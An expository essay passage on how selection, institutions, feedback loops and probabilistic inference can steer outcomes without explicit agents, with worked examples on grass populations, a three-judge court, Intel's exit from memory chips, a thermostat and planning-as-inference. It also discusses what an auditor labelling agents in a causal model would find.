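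The parallel also assumes an infinite population, because chance matters in a small one. A population often loses a promising type by chance, whereas a good Bayesian would not discard a promising hypothesis by accident. For example, if the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1.2 (following a Poisson distribution), a single deep-rooted plant on a shallow-rooted hillside has about a 69% chance that its line will die out.

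*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the replicator equation also describes individual agents who learn by trial and error. The shares in the equation are then the probabilities with which one agent chooses each action. Finding a replicator equation in a model therefore shows that something like selection is happening, but not whether it happens across a population or within a single agent.

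### How much of a change is due to selection

Populations change for other reasons too. The Price equation, named after the theorist George Price, separates selection from everything else:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

In this equation, z is any measurable trait, such as a parent plant's root depth, and w is that parent's fitness. A bar and E both mean an average over all parents, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from parents to offspring. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if parents with deeper roots tend to leave more offspring. Δz is the difference between a parent's root depth and the average root depth of its offspring.

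If shallow roots reach down 20 centimetres and deep roots 30, the covariance on the hillside is 0.5. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.1 shows that selection deepens the average root by about 0.45 centimetres in the first generation. Suppose the soil has also become stonier, and every young plant's roots are a centimetre shorter than its parent's. Then E(w Δz) is −1.1, and dividing by the mean fitness gives a reduction of 1 centimetre. The roots get shorter overall even though selection favours deep ones.

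Some biologists dismiss the Price equation as empty because it follows from definitions alone. According to Frank's *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you win by scoring one more goal than your opponent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers that this is exactly what a child learning football needs to know. In Gardner's view, the equation defines what counts as selection rather than predicting what a population will do.

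That is a fair defence, but it limits what the equation can show about optimisation. The equation can show only how much of a change came from some parents leaving more offspring than others. Because it holds for every population, including one on its way to extinction, it cannot show that a population is moving towards anything. Predicting a population's path over several generations also requires knowing how fitness and inheritance will change along the way.

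### What Fisher's theorem promises

The trait z can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is simply its variance, a measure of how much plants differ in fitness. If offspring have exactly the same fitness as their parents, the other term is zero and the Price equation becomes

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

On the hillside the variance is 0.01, so mean fitness rises by 0.01 / 1.1, from 1.1 to about 1.109. Variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls. Under these conditions, selection optimises mean fitness, which keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types is left. This happens from any starting shares that include the fittest type.

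*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) finds that mean fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutations are very rare. Suppose that one in every hundred offspring of deep-rooted plants has shallow roots, and that the reverse never happens. On a hillside that started with only deep-rooted plants, mean fitness would fall from 1.2 to 1.188 as the share of deep-rooted plants fell to 94%. The share would then stay there, because selection would replace deep-rooted plants as fast as mutation removed them.

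The result above is a simple case of what the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) sets out a reading in which the theorem describes only part of the change in mean fitness. This is more careful than the interpretation of many readers, who took Fisher to be claiming that mean fitness always increases. Natural selection alters how common each gene is. If each gene's average effect on fitness is held constant, the resulting change in mean fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variance in the fitness values predicted by adding up the average effects of each organism's genes.

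Fisher's fundamental theorem concerns only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to natural selection. Frank compares isolating this part to separating the force of gravity from the path of a falling object, which also depends on friction and on how the object started. Gravity pulls a leaf downwards even while the wind carries it up. In 1941, Fisher insisted that the theorem had never been a claim about how mean fitness evolves. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* reports that most mathematical population geneticists now accept the theorem as true but doubt that this partial change has much biological significance.

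### When selection makes everyone worse off

The careful reading matters most when plants affect one another. Suppose that in a damp valley the grass competes for light instead of water. Tall plants shade their neighbours but use energy to grow their stems. Each plant has one neighbour, chosen at random. Two short plants side by side leave 3 offspring each. A tall plant next to a short one leaves 5, and the short one leaves none. Two tall plants leave 1 each.

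Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. A plant leaves more offspring by being tall whether its neighbour is tall or short, yet two short plants do better than two tall ones. The replicator equation gives the following results when 1% of the plants are tall at the start.

| Generation | Tall plants | Fitness of short plants | Fitness of tall plants | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
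| 0 | 1% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 12% | 2.64 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 42% | 1.74 | 3.32 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| 12 | 97% | 0.09 | 1.12 | 1.09 |

Tall plants always leave more offspring than short ones, so they spread until they take over the valley. As they spread, mean fitness falls from almost 3 towards 1. Like the drivers crowding onto the narrow road, each tall plant harms its neighbour without reducing its own success.

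Fisher's partial change still occurs. When half the plants are tall, short plants have a fitness of 1.5 and tall ones 3. Selection raises mean fitness by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, 0.5625 / 2.25, or 0.25. But one generation later two thirds of the plants are tall, and both kinds leave fewer offspring because they have more tall neighbours. That lowers mean fitness by 0.61, for a net fall of 0.36.

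In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) shows that when each type's share of the population changes smoothly, mean fitness changes at a rate equal to the variance in fitness plus the average rate at which the types' own fitnesses change. The second term is zero only in special cases, such as when every type's fitness is constant. Baez concludes that variance in fitness causes change but not necessarily progress.

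The valley is still an optimising system in Alex Flint's sense. It ends up covered in tall grass from any mixture that includes some tall plants, and if someone mows down half of the tall plants before they seed, tall plants take over again. But this end state is not the best one for the grass, so anyone who assumed that selection maximises mean fitness would predict the opposite outcome.

Some populations do steadily improve a quantity other than mean fitness. Suppose each of two types does better when it is rare, and their shares settle at half and half. Near a stable mix of this kind, Harper shows, smooth selection always reduces

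D = x̂₁ ln(x̂₁ / x₁) + x̂₂ ln(x̂₂ / x₂)

where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the shares in the stable mix, x₁ and x₂ are the current shares, and ln is the natural logarithm. D is a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. It is 0.51 when the shares are 90% and 10%, 0.02 when they are 60% and 40%, and zero at the stable mix. Like the potential that the four drivers minimise, D keeps falling although no member of the population computes it. However, one has to know where the population will settle before one can write D down, so it is not much help in discovering what selection is heading for.

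### Selection that goes round in circles

Selection can also continue forever without optimising anything. For example, three types of plant might beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors. Each plant leaves 2 offspring next to the type it beats, 1 next to its own type and none next to the type that beats it. Every pair of neighbours leaves 2 offspring between them, so mean fitness is always 1, whatever each type's share of the population. If the shares change smoothly, they cycle, with each type becoming common and then giving way to the one that beats it.

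At every point on the loop some plants are fitter than others, so the part of the change due to selection is positive, but the deterioration in each type's surroundings cancels it exactly. If someone digs up some of the plants, the population moves to a different loop and stays there, much as Flint's satellite stays in its new orbit after a push. The population is therefore not an optimising system, even though selection acts on it the whole time.

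Other populations have a limit cycle, a particular loop of states to which they can return after a small disturbance. *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* (2026) shows that mean fitness may rise and fall along such a cycle while its average over time stays the same. Selection does not hold the population at any one state on the loop, though the whole loop could be called its target.

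### Who, if anyone, is the agent?

Biologists often describe evolution in the language of goals, and they disagree about how seriously to take it. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating natural selection itself as one. Wilson discusses the example of a cactus in a review of the book. One can say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from animals that would eat it. One could also say that natural selection gave the cactus spines for that purpose, as a plant breeder might. Okasha defends the first way of talking in many cases but thinks the second often leads to confusion.

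The valley of tall grass supports Okasha's warning. A breeder who wanted the valley to produce as much seed as possible would pull up the tall plants, but selection spreads them. The valley's state in twelve generations cannot affect selection now, because each type's share of the next generation depends only on the offspring that plants leave now.

Okasha's main condition for treating an organism as an agent is unity of purpose, meaning its traits evolved because they all contribute to its fitness. Some traits fail this condition. In certain flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, make the plant unable to produce pollen. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through the seed, so these genes can spread even though the plant loses a way of reproducing. Wilson objects that unity is a matter of degree, since people also have conflicting motives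 and we still regard them as agents.

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give the idea of the organism as an agent a mathematical basis. Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project links the Price equation to the mathematics of optimisation. It aims to show when evolved organisms will behave as if they were choosing the best available way to maximise their fitness. One of its papers, *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, explains that the earlier maximisation results relied on additional assumptions about genetics. According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that the general claim that selection maximises fitness has no theoretical justification, so each case needs its own evidence. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that a fully general proof is lacking but defend the idea as a practical framework.

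Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks Okasha's objection misses the point. Biologists predict a trait by working out what would be best for an agent with a particular goal, and they can do this without believing that any real organism has reached the optimum. Gardner thinks Fisher's theorem is important because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and fitness as its goal.

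Gardner also allows for agents at other levels. A white blood cell that swallows a bacterium may count as an agent in its own right or as part of the body's response, and because the body's cells are clones, both views give the same predictions. Allowing both is reasonable if one only wants to predict evolved traits, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a unique set of agent labels from the data.

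Genes raise a similar problem. Wilson describes red fire ants whose workers behead queens that carry a different version of a gene called Gp-9, probably recognising them by smell. One could say that the workers' version of the gene has the goal of eliminating its rival or, as Wilson suggests, attribute the killing to the workers rather than to the gene.

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a test that would settle many of these cases. A thing passes if it could maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. Most organisms would pass, as would a whole beehive, but a human gene would fail because it needs the cell's machinery around it in the right arrangement. Something that passes is only a candidate for having goals, and they admit that the result depends on which environment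 one chooses. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne reject the view that organisms have a kind of agency that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain.

Even biologists who agree that organisms look like maximisers argue about what they maximise. The usual answer is inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own. Selection favours helping a relative if

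r × b > c

where b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, c is the number the helper gives up, and r is how closely the two are related. Giving up one offspring so that a full sister can have three more is worthwhile, because r is one half and 1.5 is greater than 1.

Lutz Fromhage and colleagues have recently argued that organisms instead maximise "folk inclusive fitness", which also includes the effects of help or harm from others. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that this can count the same offspring twice, once for the animal that helped and once for the animal that received the help. Their argument for the older measure, inclusive fitness, is persuasive, since each offspring adds only one individual to the next generation. But the dispute shows how hard it can be to specify an agent's goal, even for someone who has already decided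 that the organism is the agent.

One test that avoids some of these difficulties is whether something would act differently if its actions had different effects. A bird that finds no food in one field and flies to another passes. A cactus that would grow the same spines in a greenhouse with no animals fails, at least for its spines, unless we count the process that created it as part of the agent. Even though the bird passes, it is not necessarily pursuing fitness. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides describe organisms as carrying out adaptations, not maximising fitness. For example, a bird may feed a cuckoo chick in its nest because feeding chicks usually helped its ancestors, although feeding the cuckoo does not help the bird.

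### What a labeller would see

A causal model of the hillside would have variables for the share of each type of grass, offspring per plant, rainfall and soil condition. Arrows would run from rainfall and soil condition to offspring per plant, and from offspring per plant and this year's shares to next year's shares. None of these variables is a decision. Labelling each plant as an agent that "wants" to leave offspring would add little, because the label would be the same on the dry hillside, where mean fitness rises, as in the valley, where it falls.

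The optimisation lies in the rule that updates the shares. The rule only multiplies each share by a birth rate and divides by the average, and it contains no description of deep roots or any other outcome. An auditor could discover that the hillside is moving towards deep-rooted grass only by running the rule for several generations, or by digging up half of the deep-rooted plants and seeing whether their share recovers.

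## How institutions hold aims that their members do not

The grain board's officials want promotion, a quiet life or a job near home, yet the board keeps enlarging its reserves. The way an institution combines its members' votes can give it an aim that they do not hold. This can also happen without voting, when working rules survive or disappear according to their results.

### Three judges and a broken contract

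Suppose three judges hear a claim that a merchant broke a contract to deliver grain. By law, the merchant is liable if there was a valid contract and the merchant breached it, and not otherwise. The judges reach these opinions:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | no | no |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Cleo | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly. If the court votes on the verdict, the merchant goes free by two votes to one, but if it votes on the two premises and then applies the law to the results, the merchant is liable. The court's view therefore depends on which questions the judges vote on, even when their opinions stay the same.

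Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, take the court case from legal scholars and show that the problem can arise in any group that has to answer connected questions. In another example, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can all bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each premise has two votes out of three, so if the company votes on the premises, it will make a sacrifice that every member opposes.

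A group can also get into this position gradually. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Unless it is willing to borrow, its earlier votes commit it to those cuts, even if most members oppose them.

### Why a cleverer voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two independent statements, such as "the contract was valid" and "the merchant breached it", along with the statement that both are true and its negation. It assumes that each member's opinions are complete (for every statement, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows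 from the statements they accept). No voting rule can guarantee that the group's opinions will have these same properties while also meeting three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of such opinions among the members.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which opinions, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

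The court example is enough to prove the theorem for three people. Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the court accepts a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that these are not both true. The court must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a valid contract and a breach. This implies that the contract was valid, which the court has rejected.

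This argument does not depend on what counts as a majority, so requiring two thirds of the votes would not help. For larger groups with an odd number of members, List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. For groups with an even number, they use a case in which equal numbers of members accept the combined statement and its negation, so the group must accept both or neither.

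Real groups give up at least one of the conditions, and their choice affects where an observer should look for the group's view. If they give up anonymity and let one person decide, the group's view is that person's. They can also do without universal domain if their members' opinions follow a certain pattern. If an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, all the supporters stand to one side of all the opponents, majority voting gives the group exactly the opinions of the member in the middle.

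Voting on premises gives up systematicity, and the group can end up with a set of opinions that no member holds, as the employees did. A group can instead accept a statement only if a large enough majority supports it, and leave the other questions open. With three statements to judge, the threshold is more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted statement, so at least one member accepts them all, and the statements cannot contradict one another. With three judges, however, more than two thirds means all three, so Ada, Ben and Cleo could not settle anything.

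In *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Romeijn prove a related result for a larger class of voting rules, including some that do not treat each statement separately. Their proof uses different assumptions about the questions and the members' opinions.

### Does the group have a mind of its own?

In later work, List and Pettit argued that some groups are agents in their own right. According to Moen's *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), they count something as an agent if it represents its surroundings, has motivations about how things should be, and can act on both. The grain board could qualify, since it has an official estimate of the harvest and a target for its reserves, and buys grain when the estimate suggests that reserves will fall short. List and Pettit compare a group's members to neurons. A board can keep the same target while its officials change, just as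 a person can keep the same intention while the activity of individual neurons varies.

The traditional objection is that talk of a group's aims is shorthand for talk of individuals' aims. The philosopher Anthony Quinton called such talk "plainly metaphorical". Ludwig (2017), in *From plural to institutional agency*, argues that one can fully understand the actions of corporations and states in terms of individual agency.

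List and Pettit's theorem is a reply to the simplest version of this objection. "The court thinks the merchant is liable" cannot always be short for "most of the judges think so", because a group must sometimes overrule a majority of its members to stay consistent. List and Pettit conclude that such groups have a "surprising degree of autonomy". This does not require the group to have a mind separate from its members' minds. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, although social scientists often need to attribute beliefs and aims to groups.

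Moen accepts the theorem but denies that it makes groups autonomous, because members know the voting rule and can vote insincerely. Suppose the court votes on premises, but Ada cares most about letting the merchant go free. She can vote that the contract was invalid. Only Cleo then votes that it was valid, so the merchant is not liable. Now suppose the court votes on the verdict, but Ada mainly wants it to recognise the contract as valid and Ben mainly wants it to recognise the breach. Both might then vote that the merchant is liable. In Moen's analysis, the members' priorities determine the outcome, not the voting rule. Whoever sets the agenda has further influence. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible outcomes, every voting rule except dictatorship is open to manipulation.

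This is a good account of a small committee whose members know one another's opinions. It is less convincing when members vote honestly or cannot guess how their colleagues will vote, because the voting rule then affects the outcome. The person who chose that rule may have retired long ago.

Even where Moen is right, the members' sincere opinions may be a poor guide to the group. Moen describes a group whose members all believe a premise, but two vote against it because accepting it would lead the group to a conclusion they oppose. The group thus officially rejects something that every member believes. Moen reasonably says that we can explain this only by looking at the individuals. But the explanation depends on their priorities, the voting rule and what they expected of one another, and an auditor would not learn these from a label such as "believes the harvest has failed".

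The theorem also leaves open whether a group is an agent in the sense that it would act differently if its actions had different effects. A court of honest judges who vote on premises may have a view that is not simply the majority's, but it would reach the same verdict whatever happened to the merchant afterwards. Finding out whether a group adapts requires testing the group itself, for instance by simulating countries under different voting rules.

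### Routines that survive by their results

An institution can also acquire an aim without any vote. *An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) explains firms' behaviour largely through their routines, which are settled ways of doing things such as setting prices, dividing budgets and choosing whom to promote. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, meaning that nobody has fully put it into words, so routines tend to persist and are hard to copy exactly. When results are poor, firms look for ways to change or replace their routines. Nelson and Winter wrote that routines "play the role that genes play" in biology, a line that *Routines in the process of organizational evolution* (Stańczyk-Hugiet, 2014) uses as an epigraph.

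A routine can spread within a single institution, even though firms cannot copy themselves as plants can. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the grain board's warehouse managers keep small reserves and run out of grain one year in five. The other half keep large reserves and run out one year in fifty. The board promotes only managers who have not run out for five years. About 33% of the managers with small reserves qualify, compared with 90% of those with large reserves, so 73% of the qualifying managers keep large reserves. If the promoted managers train their successors in their own habits, that share rises to 88% after a second round of promotions and 95% after a third.

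The replicator equation applies here too, with promotions instead of births. None of the managers needs to change habits or want a bigger board. Whoever wrote the promotion rule wanted to avoid shortages, and may have been dismayed by the cost of so many full warehouses. If a minister orders the board to sell half its grain, the managers will refill the warehouses, because the order changes neither their habits nor the promotion rule.

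Selection of this kind may be slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that organisations take time to form, change and fail, so at any moment they may be far from the pattern that selection would eventually produce.

### How Intel left the memory business

The chipmaker Intel moved away from its leaders' stated priorities. It was the first company to succeed in selling DRAM, a kind of memory chip. Burgelman (1991), in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*, writes that Intel had historically seen itself as "the DRAM company". In a memoir quoted by Commoncog, Intel's former chief executive Andrew Grove recalls that even after ten years in the business, "Intel still stood for memories".

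Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from over 80% in the 1970s to 2–3% by 1984 (Rumelt, *Intel's Fall From Grace*), but its leaders did not decide to leave the business until 1985. At the end of 1984, the company still considered DRAMs critical, although they had played only a minor role in its product mix for five years (Burgelman, 2005, *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*).

Part of the explanation may be that when factory capacity was short, Intel gave priority to the products with the highest margin per wafer (the disc of silicon from which a factory makes many chips at once). Memory chips were becoming a commodity, and specialised products such as microprocessors had higher margins. Capacity therefore moved away from memory, although spending on memory research stayed high. Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, reports Burgelman's claim that mid-level managers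 in effect took Intel out of DRAMs in 1983 and 1984 by giving the capacity to microprocessors. Grove and Gordon Moore, who ran the company, endorsed the choice afterwards.

The main rival explanation is that Japanese companies were better at making memory chips. Lécuyer reports that in 1986 about 75% of the chips from Japanese factories worked, compared with 60% of similar chips from American ones, so a Japanese factory could get a quarter more working chips from the same number. Rumelt also emphasises the Japanese companies' automation and tighter quality control. Intel had been a weak manufacturer even by local standards. In the 1970s, only 10–20% of its chips typically worked, and its equipment was in use about a fifth of the time. When demand surged in 1980, it had to send DRAM customers to Japanese suppliers. A company with Intel's costs could have lost most of the market under any rule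 for allocating capacity.

The two explanations are compatible, since competition reduced the margin on memory chips and, under the rule, lower margins meant less capacity. Competition alone does not explain why Intel shifted factory capacity away from memory while still paying for memory research and considering the product critical. If its leaders had allocated capacity according to that belief, Intel would presumably have kept more of the memory market, perhaps at a heavy loss, though the figures do not show how much more.

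This outcome could have come about without a few people choosing it. Moore and Grove's decision in 1985 cannot have caused a decline that was almost complete by 1984. The mid-level managers did choose to give capacity to microprocessors, but they could do this one batch of wafers at a time without intending to close the memory business.

The leaders bear more responsibility for the principle behind the rule. According to Lécuyer, Moore and his co-founder Robert Noyce had long aimed to sell advanced chips at high prices, then stop making them once competitors had copied them and cut prices. The margin rule served much the same purpose. But Moore and Noyce planned to replace each old chip with a better one, not to abandon memory chips. Intel is good evidence that a routine can lead a company away from its leaders' stated aims, but weaker evidence that the routine mattered more than the competition.

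### What labels on every member would show

Suppose an auditor had a model of Intel in 1983 with a correct label on every employee. The auditor could look up whether anyone was planning to leave the memory business, and who would gain if Intel did. This would help distinguish a secret plan from a drift that nobody intended. If Burgelman is right, the auditor would have found no such plan among the leaders. But someone who relied on the leaders' labels would have predicted that Intel would stay committed to memory.

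The share of wafers that went to memory chips would have been a better guide, but it would be an unlabelled number, like the price of grain. To see where Intel was heading, the auditor could lower the margin on memory chips in the model and watch capacity move to other products. The auditor could then make the leaders more attached to memory and check whether capacity moved back. If it did not, the leaders' wishes were not controlling the factories.

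If the judges' labels described only what each judge thinks of the verdict, an auditor would expect the merchant to go free, which is wrong if the court votes on premises. An auditor who also knew the voting rule and each judge's opinion on each premise could predict the verdict correctly, as long as the judges voted honestly.

Intel's managers allocated wafer capacity to the products with the highest margins, a rule simple enough for a spreadsheet to apply. If a spreadsheet had replaced the managers, the allocation would have been the same, but that part of the model would have contained no agent to label.

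## How a chain of ordinary variables can act as a controller or a planner

A spreadsheet that allocated Intel's factory capacity would still have used prices, orders and other figures that depend on people's decisions. A causal model can include a process that steers outcomes even if none of its variables represents a person's decision.

### A thermostat in three variables

Suppose a model of a heated room has three variables: a temperature reading, the gap between that reading and 20 degrees, and a heater setting. Their rules are

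gap = 20 − reading

heater = gap / 2

next reading = reading + heater

A negative setting cools the room. From 12 degrees, the room warms up like this:

| Step | Reading | Gap | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 | 0.5 |

If someone then opens a window and the reading drops to 10, it climbs again to 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The room approaches 20 degrees from any starting temperature and returns there after a disturbance, so it is an optimising system in Alex Flint's sense.

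Each rule is a fixed table. A reading of 12 always gives a gap of 8, and a gap of 8 always gives a setting of 4, whatever happens to the room afterwards. If an electrician wired the heater backwards, so that a setting of 4 cooled the room by 4 degrees, the tables would stay the same and the room would go from 12 degrees to 8, then 2, then −7. The thermostat is not an agent, because it would not change how it acts if its actions had a different effect.

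The steering is visible only when one follows the loop through time. At any one moment, the model shows that the reading determines the gap and the gap determines the setting. Arrows in a causal model normally cannot form a cycle, so modellers often give each variable a new copy at every time step, as Madapathi (2026) does in *Outcome-Aware Agents*. A hundred steps of the thermostat then become a chain of 300 variables, and an auditor who examined them one at a time would find only simple arithmetic.

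In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also argue that a world model is unlikely to contain a hidden agent because the agent's planning would use up limited computing power and make the model's predictions worse. Neither this nor the penalty on longer theories rules out the thermostat. If the room has one, the thermostat's rules are short and accurate, and a model without them would predict the temperature badly. The argument may well hold for agents that the data do not require, but it gives no reason to expect a good model to contain nothing that steers.

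### Where the target seems to be

Which variable someone would mark as holding the target depends on how the modeller divided the thermostat into variables. Here they would probably choose the gap, because its rule contains the number 20. All four versions below produce the same readings of 12, 16, 18 and 19.

| Division | Rules | Number that looks like a target |
|---|---|---|
| Original | gap = 20 − reading; heater = gap / 2 | 20, in the gap |
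| Gap merged into heater | heater = 10 − reading / 2 | 10, in the heater |
| Gap split in two | shortfall = 8 − reading; need = shortfall + 12; heater = need / 2 | 8, in the shortfall |
| Everything merged | next reading = 10 + reading / 2 | 10, in the reading |

Only the original version contains the number 20. The room still settles at 20 in the other versions, because 20 is the only number that equals 10 plus half of itself.

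The fully merged version also fits a room with no heater. If the outside air is at 20 degrees and the room's temperature moves halfway towards it at each step, the temperature follows the same equation. To distinguish the two rooms, one would have to unplug the heater or change the outside temperature, and the merged model has no variable for either.

The room may not settle at 20 degrees even if a rule contains that number. On a cold night that takes 2 degrees out of the room at every step, the thermostat holds it at 16, because a gap of 4 produces enough heat to replace the loss. Without that loss, the room settles at 17 if the sensor reads 3 degrees too high. If the heater setting is instead two and a half times the gap, rather than half of it, the room swings from 12 degrees to 32, 2 and 47. The rule for the gap is the same in all these cases, so the target is a property of the whole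 loop and its surroundings.

One can also describe the thermostat's goal in several ways. "Keep the room at 20" and "keep the reading at 20" lead to the same predictions until the sensor goes wrong. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that it is hard to tell a system directed at one goal from one directed at a more finely specified goal. This is hard for researchers who look inside a system as well as for those who only watch its behaviour.

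Still, some divisions into variables are better than others. Madapathi trained models to predict the effects of actions in artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables, then used the predictions to avoid unsafe actions. The rate of unsafe outcomes is given on a scale from 0, for a planner using the true rules, to 1, for a planner using a rule that actions change nothing. In the smaller systems, the rate was 0.25 when the model used the variables that actions set, and 0.68 when a model of the same design learned its own hidden variables. The second rate was higher because setting a hidden variable did not correspond to the intended action.

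This is a good reason to prefer variables that people can set separately, such as the heater. It rules out the fully merged thermostat but leaves the other three, which all correctly predict what happens when someone unplugs the heater. Which variable seems to contain the target still depends on the choice among the three. Programmers face a similar choice when they divide a learning program into an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which scores them.

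### Asking for success and getting an action

The thermostat's rules determine its target, even if the target doesn't appear in any single rule. Some models have no target until someone asks a question. Suppose a model of grain shipments has two variables, the route a shipment took and whether it arrived. Half the shipments go by road, and 90% of those arrive. The other half go by river, and 10% of those arrive. The model only records what happened, and nothing in it pushes grain towards either route.

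If we learn that a shipment arrived, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it went by road:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The calculation identified the better route, although we asked only what had probably happened. If we ask about a shipment that failed to arrive, the same model gives a 90% probability that it went by river. The query sets the goal, so changing one word of it reverses the recommendation. Giving Flint's robot a new target required changing a few bits in its memory, but here the model does not change.

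For more than twenty years, researchers have used this trick to make plans. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with their own prior probabilities. The plan comes from inferring those actions on the assumption that the system reaches the goal within a set number of steps. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, suggested that brains might plan in a similar way, by assuming that a reward will come and working backwards to the actions that make it most plausible.

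A more demanding query gives a sharper answer. Suppose three shipments take the same route, that route is equally likely to be the road or the river, and each shipment's fate is independent of the others'. If all three arrive, the probability that they went by road is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.729 / 0.730

or 99.9%. Repeating the single query has the same effect if we use each answer as the prior for the next question. The road's probability rises from 50% to 90%, then 98.8% and 99.9%. The road gains probability exactly as a type of grass gains share under the replicator equation, with the chance of arrival in place of fitness.

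The answer also depends on how often people use each route. If only one shipment in a hundred had gone by road, conditioning on a single success would give the road a probability of 8%, since most of the shipments that arrived would have gone by river. Conditioning on three successes would raise it to 88%. A query that requires only one success therefore mainly returns common behaviour, while requiring more successes can return behaviour that is effective but rare.

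Many goals are matters of degree. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, handles these by adding an "optimality variable" at each time step, which is true with probability

exp(reward)

where rewards are zero or negative. Conditioning on all these variables being true multiplies the probability of each course of events by the exponential of its total reward. If every action has a predictable result and no action is more common than another at the start, the most probable plan is then the one with the highest reward.

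Levine shows that one can remove the optimality variables and multiply the probabilities by the same factors directly, without changing any of the results. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) also does without these variables. Its method infers a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and gives more weight to policies with a higher average reward. In both cases the goal is a set of weights on possibilities and has no named variable, so an auditor could not find it by looking for optimality variables.

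### When the likely action is a bad choice

Asking which action probably led to success is different from asking what would happen if someone took that action. For the shipments, both questions lead to choosing the road, but they can lead to different choices for several reasons.

One reason is that the inference gives too much weight to good luck. Suppose a merchant always loses one sack of grain to tolls on the valley road, but on the mountain pass loses nothing in clear weather and ten sacks in snow, which are equally likely. The pass is much worse on average, with a loss of five sacks. Under Levine's formula, with each lost sack counting as a reward of −1, the valley gets a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37. The pass gets 0.50, almost entirely from the days with clear weather, so the inference gives the pass a probability of 58% and the valley 42%. It also puts the probability of clear weather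 for someone taking the pass at over 99.99%, although the merchant's wish to save grain has no effect on the weather.

Levine's remedy is to keep the weather at its true probabilities and let the query change only the choice of route. The valley then gets 98%. Researchers are still refining such corrections. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) says that conditioning on a goal favours histories in which chance events go well. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) calls this "optimistic inference" and attributes a correction to Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues.

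Hidden information is another reason. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine an expert who knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and always buys or sells accordingly. A model that sees the trades but not the expert's information learns that every purchase makes a profit, and so does every sale. For someone without that information, a purchase makes a profit only half the time:

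P(profit | buy) = 1, but P(profit | do(buy)) = 0.5

The model is right about the expert, but it makes a mistake when it chooses a trade itself and then treats that choice as evidence that the stock will rise. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such mistakes delusions and recommends treating a model's own actions as interventions once it has generated them. As Madapathi notes, the two probabilities are the same if the model sees the full state of the system and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the result.

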